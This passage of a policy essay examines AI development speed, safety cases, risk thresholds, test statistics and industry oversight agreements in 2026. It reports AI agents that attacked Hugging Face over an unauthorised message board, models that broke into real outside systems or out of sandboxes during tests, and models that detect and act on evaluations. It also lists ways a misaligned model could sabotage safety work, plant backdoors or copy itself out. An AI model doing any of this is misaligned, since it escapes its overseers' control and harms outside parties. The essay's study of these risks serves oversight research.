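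AI progress probably speeds up only some of the work that makes AI safer. Better models can speed up the search for faults in other models, but they help much less with legislation, the training of inspectors or negotiations between governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about accelerating all technologies together, whereas an AI race mostly speeds up capability. They point out that it may be safer to accelerate technologies selectively, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens.

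Speed doesn't reduce step hazard, the danger of creating something new, because developers still run the same risky experiments, only sooner. It adds danger if they start the next experiment before learning from the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that acceleration can raise total risk when policy fails badly enough, and a race in which each developer ignores its rivals' losses looks like a serious failure. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that AI is developing too slowly now.

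### Influence from the front

A developer might accept that the race is too fast and still think that it should stay near the front itself. The argument is that someone will build the technology anyway and that leading companies set the standards others follow. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between reckless speed and leaving AI to authoritarian powers. By proving that a careful developer can succeed commercially, the company would make safety something that developers compete on.

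Rivals sometimes adopt the same practices, as with safety policies and OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, but it is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), a post published six days before Amodei's essay, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. The Hugging Face breach may have frightened both companies into similar conclusions.

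In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one winning, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Both remarks could be true of a sincere company as well as a cynical one, because a developer that believed it could gain influence by leading the race would also want to win and raise money.

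The evidence would be stronger if a rival copied a practice that slowed it down, without a law or an accident forcing it to. Anthropic's November delays could test this, but as of early December it is too soon to tell. The argument would gain support if OpenAI or Google DeepMind soon introduced its own waiting period before using new models in research, and lose support if they kept their pace and took Anthropic's customers.

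The influence also has to outweigh the harm the careful developer does by speeding up the race. In Gan's model, a third developer adds 22 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while a 25% improvement in the productivity of safety research removes only 9. On those assumptions, a careful newcomer would have to raise the whole field's safety productivity by far more than 25% to offset the risk added by its own arrival. Its net effect looks better if investors would otherwise have funded a careless company. Nobody can observe what investors would have done otherwise, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

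### Learning from use

Some faults appear only when many people use a system. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model each day, about 100 of them will contain the fault. Users also try things that testers would not think of. Schools, banks and hospitals find out what they need to change once they use the system.

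Bostrom describes a risk of pausing the development of new models while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ended, capability could jump suddenly in a world that had never got used to the intermediate systems.

Learning this way works for harms that people can notice and reverse. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct the model and compensate the customer. But a developer cannot recall an engineered virus, or open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. It may learn just as clear a lesson from these harms, but too late to prevent them. Sensible release conditions would therefore be light for reversible harms that a company can pay for, and strict for irreversible harms, even unlikely ones.

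The Hugging Face breach was a lesson that hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies should learn as much as they can from weak models, because the same mistakes will do more damage with strong ones.

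This supports using each generation widely, in stages, and leaving enough time before the next one to learn from it, but not making each generation arrive sooner. A hospital that has spent a year learning where one model fails gains little from that knowledge if a very different model replaces it the next month.

The essay *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that society shouldn't try to slow AI's improvement or deployment, because the serious problems are social and political. This is plausible for unemployment or the concentration of wealth, but less convincing for agents that break out of a test environment, which would be dangerous under any economic system.

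### Rules that protect the largest companies

Who owns the technology still matters, because safety rules can entrench the current owners. Suppose a release condition requires $20 million of testing. Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours at its latest reported revenue, while a start-up might have to spend everything it has.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, thinks the purpose of a moratorium is to protect AI companies from competition. Customers can switch chatbots almost for free. Doctorow writes that OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude almost overnight after a major update, and that every maker of AI gadgets he questioned at a trade fair could switch supplier with a click. So each company has to keep paying for new models instead of collecting its profits. The companies would like to agree to stop competing,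 but antitrust law forbids it, and Chinese open-weight models only four months behind would take their customers. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence could help the companies by persuading a government to permit the agreement and ban the open models.

The account of the companies' incentives is persuasive, and firms in the economists' models can also be better off when they all slow down. But a rule that raises profits can still prevent a disaster, so the argument also depends on Doctorow's other premise, that the danger is imaginary. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow says he does not believe that AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. He compares spending on protection against superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God just in case, and asks how anyone would know when the bet had been lost. The breach at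 Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because the agents did not have to be conscious or superhuman to carry it out.

Investors have raised the same worry about concentration. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss the growing push to restrict open models and what would happen if a few frontier developers came to dominate. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, believes open models are critical for security, innovation and competition, but he is not a neutral judge because his firm invests in technology companies. The discussion took place seven weeks before Amodei's plan, so it was not a reply to it. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, also warns of an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is a little more credible because he owns a stake in Anthropic and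 might profit from an oligopoly.

Market concentration would be a problem even without safety rules. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and serving one more customer costs very little. Three years later, several companies still compete at the frontier, so the tendency has been weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. Part of the reason is that customers can switch providers easily, so companies struggle to keep them even though the market is hard to enter.

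Regulators can design conditions that do less to protect incumbents:

- They can exempt small models, pay for some of the testing through a levy on large developers, and apply the same tests to the models that incumbents use internally.
- They can require leading companies to serve customers and competitors on equal terms, as Vipra and Korinek suggest, and to make their services work with others.
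- They can limit how far the frontier advances without limiting how fast each company grows. If a leader at 100 and a follower at 80 may each grow by 10%, the gap widens from 20 to 22. If both may go up to 105, the follower can catch up. In the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it draws level while the leader may wait.

More competitors usually make an unregulated race more dangerous, but a rule that applies to all of them removes much of that danger. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Regulating, fast and slow* that competition in turn strengthens enforcement, because corporations without external discipline become ungovernable. He objects to rules that replace competition, not to regulation as such.

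David Sacks mocks Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both could be right, since a worthwhile safety check can still be badly run.

### What the extra time is for

Delay is easier to defend if something useful happens in the meantime. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei's objection was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently in the world and had little capacity to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve alignment by studying them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

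Amodei now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how to use the technology. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's, except that Bostrom expects the most productive period for safety research to begin when the final system exists, while Amodei thinks today's models are already close enough to be worth studying.

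Amodei doesn't say how much the risk would fall, but a small drop would be enough to justify a year's delay. If the risk is 20%, the first row of the table shows that the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. With realistic death rates, about half a point is enough. Anyone who thinks alignment research is making real progress should find it easy to believe that a year would lower the risk by that much.

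His objection to the 2023 pause was also too narrow. Weak models may have been poor subjects for alignment research, but governments did not need strong ones to train inspectors, draft laws or work out how to check a rival's computing centres. That work takes years, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for much of it in July 2026. Bostrom describes a political risk of pausing early, which is that people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help, but governments could have done this work without a pause.

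A delay can also be wasted. During a pause in training, a developer could put its researchers to work on more efficient algorithms and buy more chips, then resume with a larger jump than before. To prevent this, a developer could announce in advance which faults it will study, how much computing power it will devote to them, and which results would let it proceed or make it wait longer.

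## What evidence would show that a system is safe enough

A developer that promises to wait for certain results has to decide what those results must show. A testable claim that a system is "safe enough" has to state the harm, the use, the acceptable probability of that harm, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. For example, a developer might claim that the evidence justifies 95% confidence that a model will cause at most one fatal error per 10 million prescriptions when doctors use it to draft prescriptions and check every draft.

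If the doctors stop checking, the claim no longer covers what they are doing, even though the model is the same. The same problem arises with real products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Evidence that Fable's safeguards work is little evidence that Mythos is safe, because Mythos's safety depends more on Anthropic choosing its customers well.

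It is easy to confuse the probability that a system will fail with confidence, which describes how good the evidence for that probability is. A model that passes ten tests out of ten may be extremely safe, but a model that fails a quarter of the time would also pass all ten about once in 18 attempts.

Proposals for regulation often postpone decisions about how to measure risk and where to set thresholds. OpenAI proposed a framework for governing frontier AI to policymakers in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that it covers these questions far less fully than it covers preemption (federal law overriding state law).

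### Absolute limits, cost-benefit tests and marginal risk

An absolute limit is a level of risk that no system may exceed. A cost-benefit test allows any risk that the benefits outweigh. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to existing risk, including the risk from systems that rivals have already released.

Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives a year through better medical care but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected death toll is 1,000 a year, so the model passes a cost-benefit test that counts lives. It fails a test that caps the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1 in 100,000. If a rival already sells a model that makes the same disaster just as likely, the first model might pass a test of marginal risk even if it saved nobody.

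Bostrom's rule for choosing a launch date is a cost-benefit test, and its result depends heavily on whose lives count. A company that applies such a test to its own product also has an interest in the result. Other industries partly avoid this problem by having government agencies set the limits. According to *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the think tank CFG, agencies in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. Companies then have to show that their products are suitably safe.

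A single company deciding whether to withhold a model can reasonably ask about marginal risk, because withholding the model prevents very little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But marginal risk becomes a problem when every company uses it as a standard.

Suppose three companies each allow a new model to be at most 20% more dangerous than the most dangerous model on the market, which currently carries a 0.10% yearly risk of catastrophe. Company A releases a model at 0.12%, which raises the baseline, so company B may go to 0.144% and company C to 0.173%. Company A may then release another model at 0.207%.

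| Releases by each company | Yearly risk from the newest model | Under an absolute limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | Allowed |
| 2 | 0.30% | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.52% | Blocked |
| 5 | 1.54% | Blocked |

After each company has made five releases, the newest model is 15 times as dangerous as the one they started from, and no company has broken its rule. Every company can act in good faith and truthfully say that its release made only a small difference.

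Marginal risk can mislead even when total risk is not rising. If terrorists can get the same help from any of three models, and that help raises the chance of an attack by 1 percentage point, withdrawing one model does not reduce the risk. The terrorists can still use the other two, so each company's marginal risk is zero. A regulator has to assess the three models together to find the 1-point increase.

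The argument from marginal risk is much weaker when the danger is loss of control. A rival's runaway agents don't make a company's own agents any less likely to escape, so the marginal risk of each new system is close to its full risk. Competitor clauses therefore make more sense for misuse than for misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

### A cap on each company's risk

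In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a version of the absolute limit. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap it. In the Project's three-company worked example, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe during takeoff from 75% to about 40%.

The 40% is as much a judgment as the 75%. If the three companies contributed equally and independently, lowering the total risk from 75% to 40% would mean lowering each company's risk from 37% to about 16%. Six companies at 16% each would bring the total back up to 64%, so a cap on each company's risk doesn't limit the total if it ignores the number of companies. To keep the total chance of catastrophe to 1%, a government would have to hold each of three companies to about a third of a percent.

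The 40% also strongly affects Gan's results. Gan represents the proposal as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that this pause lowers the risk to 40%. The estimate that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the later hazard therefore comes largely from the Project's judgment. If the cap lowered the risk only to 50%, Gan's model could no longer explain why developers race as fast as assumed. For readers who think the risk at full speed is 25%, Gan scales the effect of the cap proportionally, which gives a risk of 10%.

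A cap also requires assessors to put a number on the risk, and two competent assessors could easily arrive at 2% and 20% for the same company. If the cap were 5%, the company would pass or fail depending on which assessor the government believed, so the government would need to see how each reached their estimate.

### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning for why a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides one into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It also describes the usual procedure, in which the developer prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it.

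Britain began to require safety cases from the operators of offshore platforms after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Researchers adapted the method to frontier AI in 2024. That year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a framework that sorted the possible arguments by type, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, later built on it.

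Take the claim that agents running on a certain model will not carry out a major cyberattack. A developer could argue for it in three main ways:

- The model lacks the ability. Experts gave it every help they could, and it still failed to break into a well-defended network.
- Safeguards prevent the harm. The model could break in, but it works in a sealed environment and a monitor stops suspicious actions.
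- The developer can trust the model. It could get out and attack, but it reliably stays within its instructions.

Each argument rests on smaller claims. The argument from safeguards might require both that the monitor catches 99% of attempts and that the agents have no route around it. The developer could support the first claim by having testers make thousands of attempts, and the second by having engineers check every connection. Both claims must hold, because a monitor can only catch attempts on the channels it covers. At OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through an unauthorised message board, and a monitor that didn't cover such a board could miss those messages even if it caught everything else.

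The argument that a system is safe because it is incapable of serious harm is usually the easiest to make and the first to stop holding as systems improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies then had to argue that their safeguards worked, since they could no longer argue that their models were incapable.

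By 2026, a developer's safety argument could contain dozens of claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument about misalignment. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment has gone unnoticed. It supports the second claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, details of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and direct tests of their alignment.

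Several safety arguments are better than one only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose there are three arguments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and disaster is avoided if any one of them is right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. But a model that hid its abilities might also hide its motives and evade its monitors. If one kind of deception could defeat all three arguments, the chance that they are all wrong could be close to 10%.

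Verbal probabilities make such a case hard to compare with a limit. If undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", meaning 1%, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain it, meaning 75%, the chance of undetected misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.25%. If the same words mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%, nine times as high. A 1% cap would allow deployment at the first figure but not the second. Anthropic may well be right to avoid false precision, but a regulator cannot enforce a numerical limit using only verbal estimates.

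The hardest claim to support is probably that Anthropic has considered the right dangers. Its risk report states this claim separately, which is good practice because a detailed argument about known dangers can easily distract readers from dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What 10,000 clean trials allow

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.03%, each trial would have a 99.97% chance of passing, and all 10,000 would pass about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). If the rate were higher, a clean run would be even less likely. So after 10,000 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%.

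If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar use is no higher than about 0.03%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, as long as none fail. At a million similar uses a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure. If they saw a single failure in 10,000 trials, the limit would rise to about 0.047%, or 470 failures a day.

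A rate of 300 failures a day may be acceptable when a failure means a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but tests of this kind cannot provide nearly enough evidence when a failure would be a disaster that must never happen. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be so rare that engineers commonly work to one in a billion flight hours. Instead of flying a new airliner for 3 billion hours to check this, engineers test the parts, work out how failures could combine, and add backups that fail for different reasons. They can do this because they understand how the parts work, which is much less true of a neural network.

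The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If customers use the model in a language or a type of software that the testers left out, the 10,000 trials provide no evidence about that use.

It also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the same clean run is consistent with a rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures a day. UK AISI treats its counts of models cheating in evaluations as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of a missed failure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had broken into real outside systems. A fourth case turned up in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million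 that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but four cases in 481 million is not a failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no outside system to break into.

### A model that suspects a test

Current AI models often suspect when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. This breaks the most important assumption behind the calculation, which is that the model behaves the same way in tests and real use.

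Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 trials without a failure, only 1,000 are then evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Those 1,000 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day, instead of 300 if all 10,000 trials had counted. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would show how it behaves in real use.

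This can happen without the model plotting anything. Training may have taught it to behave best in certain situations, just as a driver slows down near a speed camera without planning to speed elsewhere.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. So tests that a model recognises can overstate or understate the danger of real use, and nobody knows which without further evidence.

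Testers have several ways to check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. They can build tests from records of real work, so that the tests resemble it. They can compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. They can also try to suppress the signs of suspicion inside the network and see whether the model's behaviour changes. None of these methods is conclusive, especially if a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

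### The release of Claude Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic explained that it had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" later that month. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. Raising the rating in response to the incidents was a proper use of evidence, but Anthropic attached no number to it, and the change did not stop the next releases.

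Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often it used credentials or files from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

A fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 stays within a sandbox much more reliably than Mythos 5 did, at least in tests like these. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is very weak evidence, because the two models would differ by only two cases if each were tested on 1,000 scenarios.

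The 3.1% is not the chance of an incident in ordinary use, where most sandboxes are not deliberately weak and most misused credentials do little harm. That chance depends on how often the model gets the opportunity. If one task in 1,000 offered a similar gap, and the model behaved as it did in the test, a million tasks a day would produce about 31 such breaches. A company would also need to know how many of the 31 its monitors would catch.

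It is much less certain that the model would behave the same way outside the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on it by examining activity inside the network. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, it found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32% (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong, 2026).

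Neither figure means that Mythos 5.2 was pretending to be safe, since a model might suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude call for this. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This is fair, though the effect would be hard to measure. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, 1,000 runs leave only 40 in which it doesn't. At a 3% rate of misbehaviour, testers would expect about one case among those 40, which is too few for a useful comparison with the other 960.

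Monitoring after release could make up for weak tests. Developers commonly monitor an AI model by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The argument that safeguards prevent the harm may therefore be weakening at the same time as the argument that the model can be trusted.

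Outside tests covered other dangers. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It wrote this about an early snapshot of the model on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low and that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but he wants to know what result would have met that threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. The same proportional increase for the next model would bring the estimate to about 27 days, which could look like another modest step if no number has been fixed in advance.

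Mowshowitz writes that "the frog continues to boil". This resembles the drift among the three companies, except that Anthropic is comparing each model with its own previous one. Anthropic also had other reasons for its decision. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgment. Those are sensible grounds for thinking that this model is below the threshold, but they don't establish where the threshold is.

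On this evidence, the release looks defensible as an improvement on Mythos 5. But to show that it was safe enough in an absolute sense, Anthropic would need to accompany its "low" rating with a probability, a level of confidence and some estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

### Conditions for models inside the company

Tests before release don't cover internal use, so a developer could still use a model that fails them. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, by the AI company Conjecture, adds that someone could still leak or steal the failed model. It concludes that regulators need the power to stop a training run.

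Internal use may be more dangerous than external use. In a risk report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers six ways a misaligned model could contribute to a disaster. It could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage particular safety projects, hide backdoors in code for later models to use, poison later models' training data, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. All six could begin before any customer has used the model. In its August report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

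Safety conditions should apply to testing as well as deployment. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%, but even 10% is far too high for a test connected to the real world. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

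This creates a circular problem, because developers need to use a model to find out whether it is safe to use. They can get around it by giving the model more freedom as the evidence builds up. A new model could start in a sealed environment with no internet connection. If it passed its tests there, 50 researchers could use it for a month while others reviewed every log. It could write code for the whole company or help train its successor only after that. Each step would need its own safety case, because the uses and harms differ.

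*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single national project be required to make a safety case before each new stage of development, and that a board of technical experts have the power to refuse a new training run or an expansion of the system's permissions. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Competing companies could use the same checkpoints, but each would be reluctant to spend a month on a step that its rivals skipped. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only one such step.

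A developer may produce many versions of a model in a month, and nobody could write a full safety case for each. The campaign group ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications with no significant increase in capability. This is practical, but increases too small to count as significant could add up to a large one. Twenty upgrades of 5% each, for example, would make a model about 2.7 times as capable. To prevent this, a regulator could compare each version with the last one that had a full review, rather than with the one before it.

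### Who has to prove what

Evidence about frontier models is often too weak to show whether they are safe enough, so the same test results can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.01% and the only evidence is 10,000 trials without a failure, which is consistent with any rate up to 0.03%. If the developer must prove that its model is below the limit, it cannot release the model, but if a regulator must prove that the model is above the limit, the release goes ahead.

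In the four industries that CFG studied, the burden of proof falls on the company. ControlAI wants the same for AI, and would forbid developing or deploying any system unless someone can make a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities. Strict enforcement might stop frontier development altogether, since nobody can yet prove that a highly capable model is trustworthy. Supporters might welcome that, but the people who would have benefited from the model would lose those benefits. If the rule covers development, developers would also have to prove something about a model that doesn't exist yet, so the first safety case would have to rest on forecasts and on plans to stop if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

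Leaving the burden with the public also has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. In the worst cases, that evidence would arrive only when the disaster happened.

Who bears the burden of proof could reasonably depend on whether the harm is reversible. If it is, a regulator might allow a release unless someone shows that it is dangerous. If it isn't, the developer should have to show that the risk is below the limit. The developer has the model, the training records and the logs, so it can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else. The burden of proof also affects how hard the developer looks for danger. A developer that may release until someone proves danger gains nothing commercially from a better test and might lose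 a product, whereas one that must prove safety has a reason to pay for better tests, including ones that its models don't recognise as tests.

A developer that cannot show its system is safe enough for unrestricted use may still be able to show it is safe enough for a limited release, such as to 1,000 vetted customers whose agents have no internet access. It could then use what it learned from that release to apply for a broader one.

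## Who checks the developer, and who can stop it

A developer that applies for a broader release needs somebody to apply to. At the moment the people who decide usually work for the developer, and outsiders see only what it chooses to show them. Four questions show how well a checker can supply the governance that Weidinger asked for:

1. What can the checker see?
2. Who chooses and pays the checker?
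3. May the checker publish what it finds?
4. Can the checker halt training or release?

Suppose a developer skips a safety test in March and plans to release the model in April. A checker that sees only the finished model will probably never find out. A checker that depends on the developer for its fees may find out but word its report gently. If the checker can't publish its report, only the developer will see it. If the checker can't halt the release, the developer may still release the model in April, however good the report is.

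A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. An evaluator with no veto still has some power if it can publish its findings freely, because customers, investors and politicians may react.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the title, "super intelligence" covers much more than AI that outperforms the best humans. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

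The Accord is about a page long, and most of its wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
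2. An internal team makes sure that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The controls apply during training, so they usefully cover unreleased prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But the auditor is asked only whether the controls work "as intended", and each company decides what it intends. If a company intends its monitor to review 1% of its agents' actions, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even if 1% is too little.

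The Accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors report to the board committee, and nothing requires the company to publish their reports, although the signatories write that the audits will give the public confidence. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan's model predicts that it would do little to slow the race. The text doesn't specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, or what happens if the auditor objects to a release.

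The best defence of the Accord is that it gives six rivals the same baseline. Two weeks earlier, Musk's reply to Amodei's plan had committed xAI to nothing specific, but xAI has now promised outside audits and board oversight like the others. A company that hires an auditor now knows that its five rivals have promised to do the same. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The vice president defended the general approach, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, which gives legislators a text to start from.

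Critics object that the Accord leaves companies to check themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Both the defence and the criticism seem right when applied to signatories that followed others' lead, such as xAI and Meta, because a weak common promise commits a company to more if it had promised less, but adds little if it had already promised more.

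### The 31 December deadline

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

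The deadline applies to Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It doesn't apply to smaller developers, to anyone in China, or to Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord.

A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no date for finishing an audit, no penalty for missing the deadline and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. Oddly, companies also have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. An auditor could use January to help write better standards, but would then be auditing its own work.

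The choice of auditor will matter more than the date. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm that checks that a company followed its procedures, or a research group that tries to break its safeguards. The firm might find that staff had completed every required test, while the research group might find that the model recognised the tests.

The Force may provide a view across companies that no single auditor could. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If OpenAI had reported strange messages between its agents in May, Anthropic might have looked for the same thing in its own tests. The Force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late notification or a failure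 to take responsibility, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. They gave themselves 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

### Evaluators inside the company

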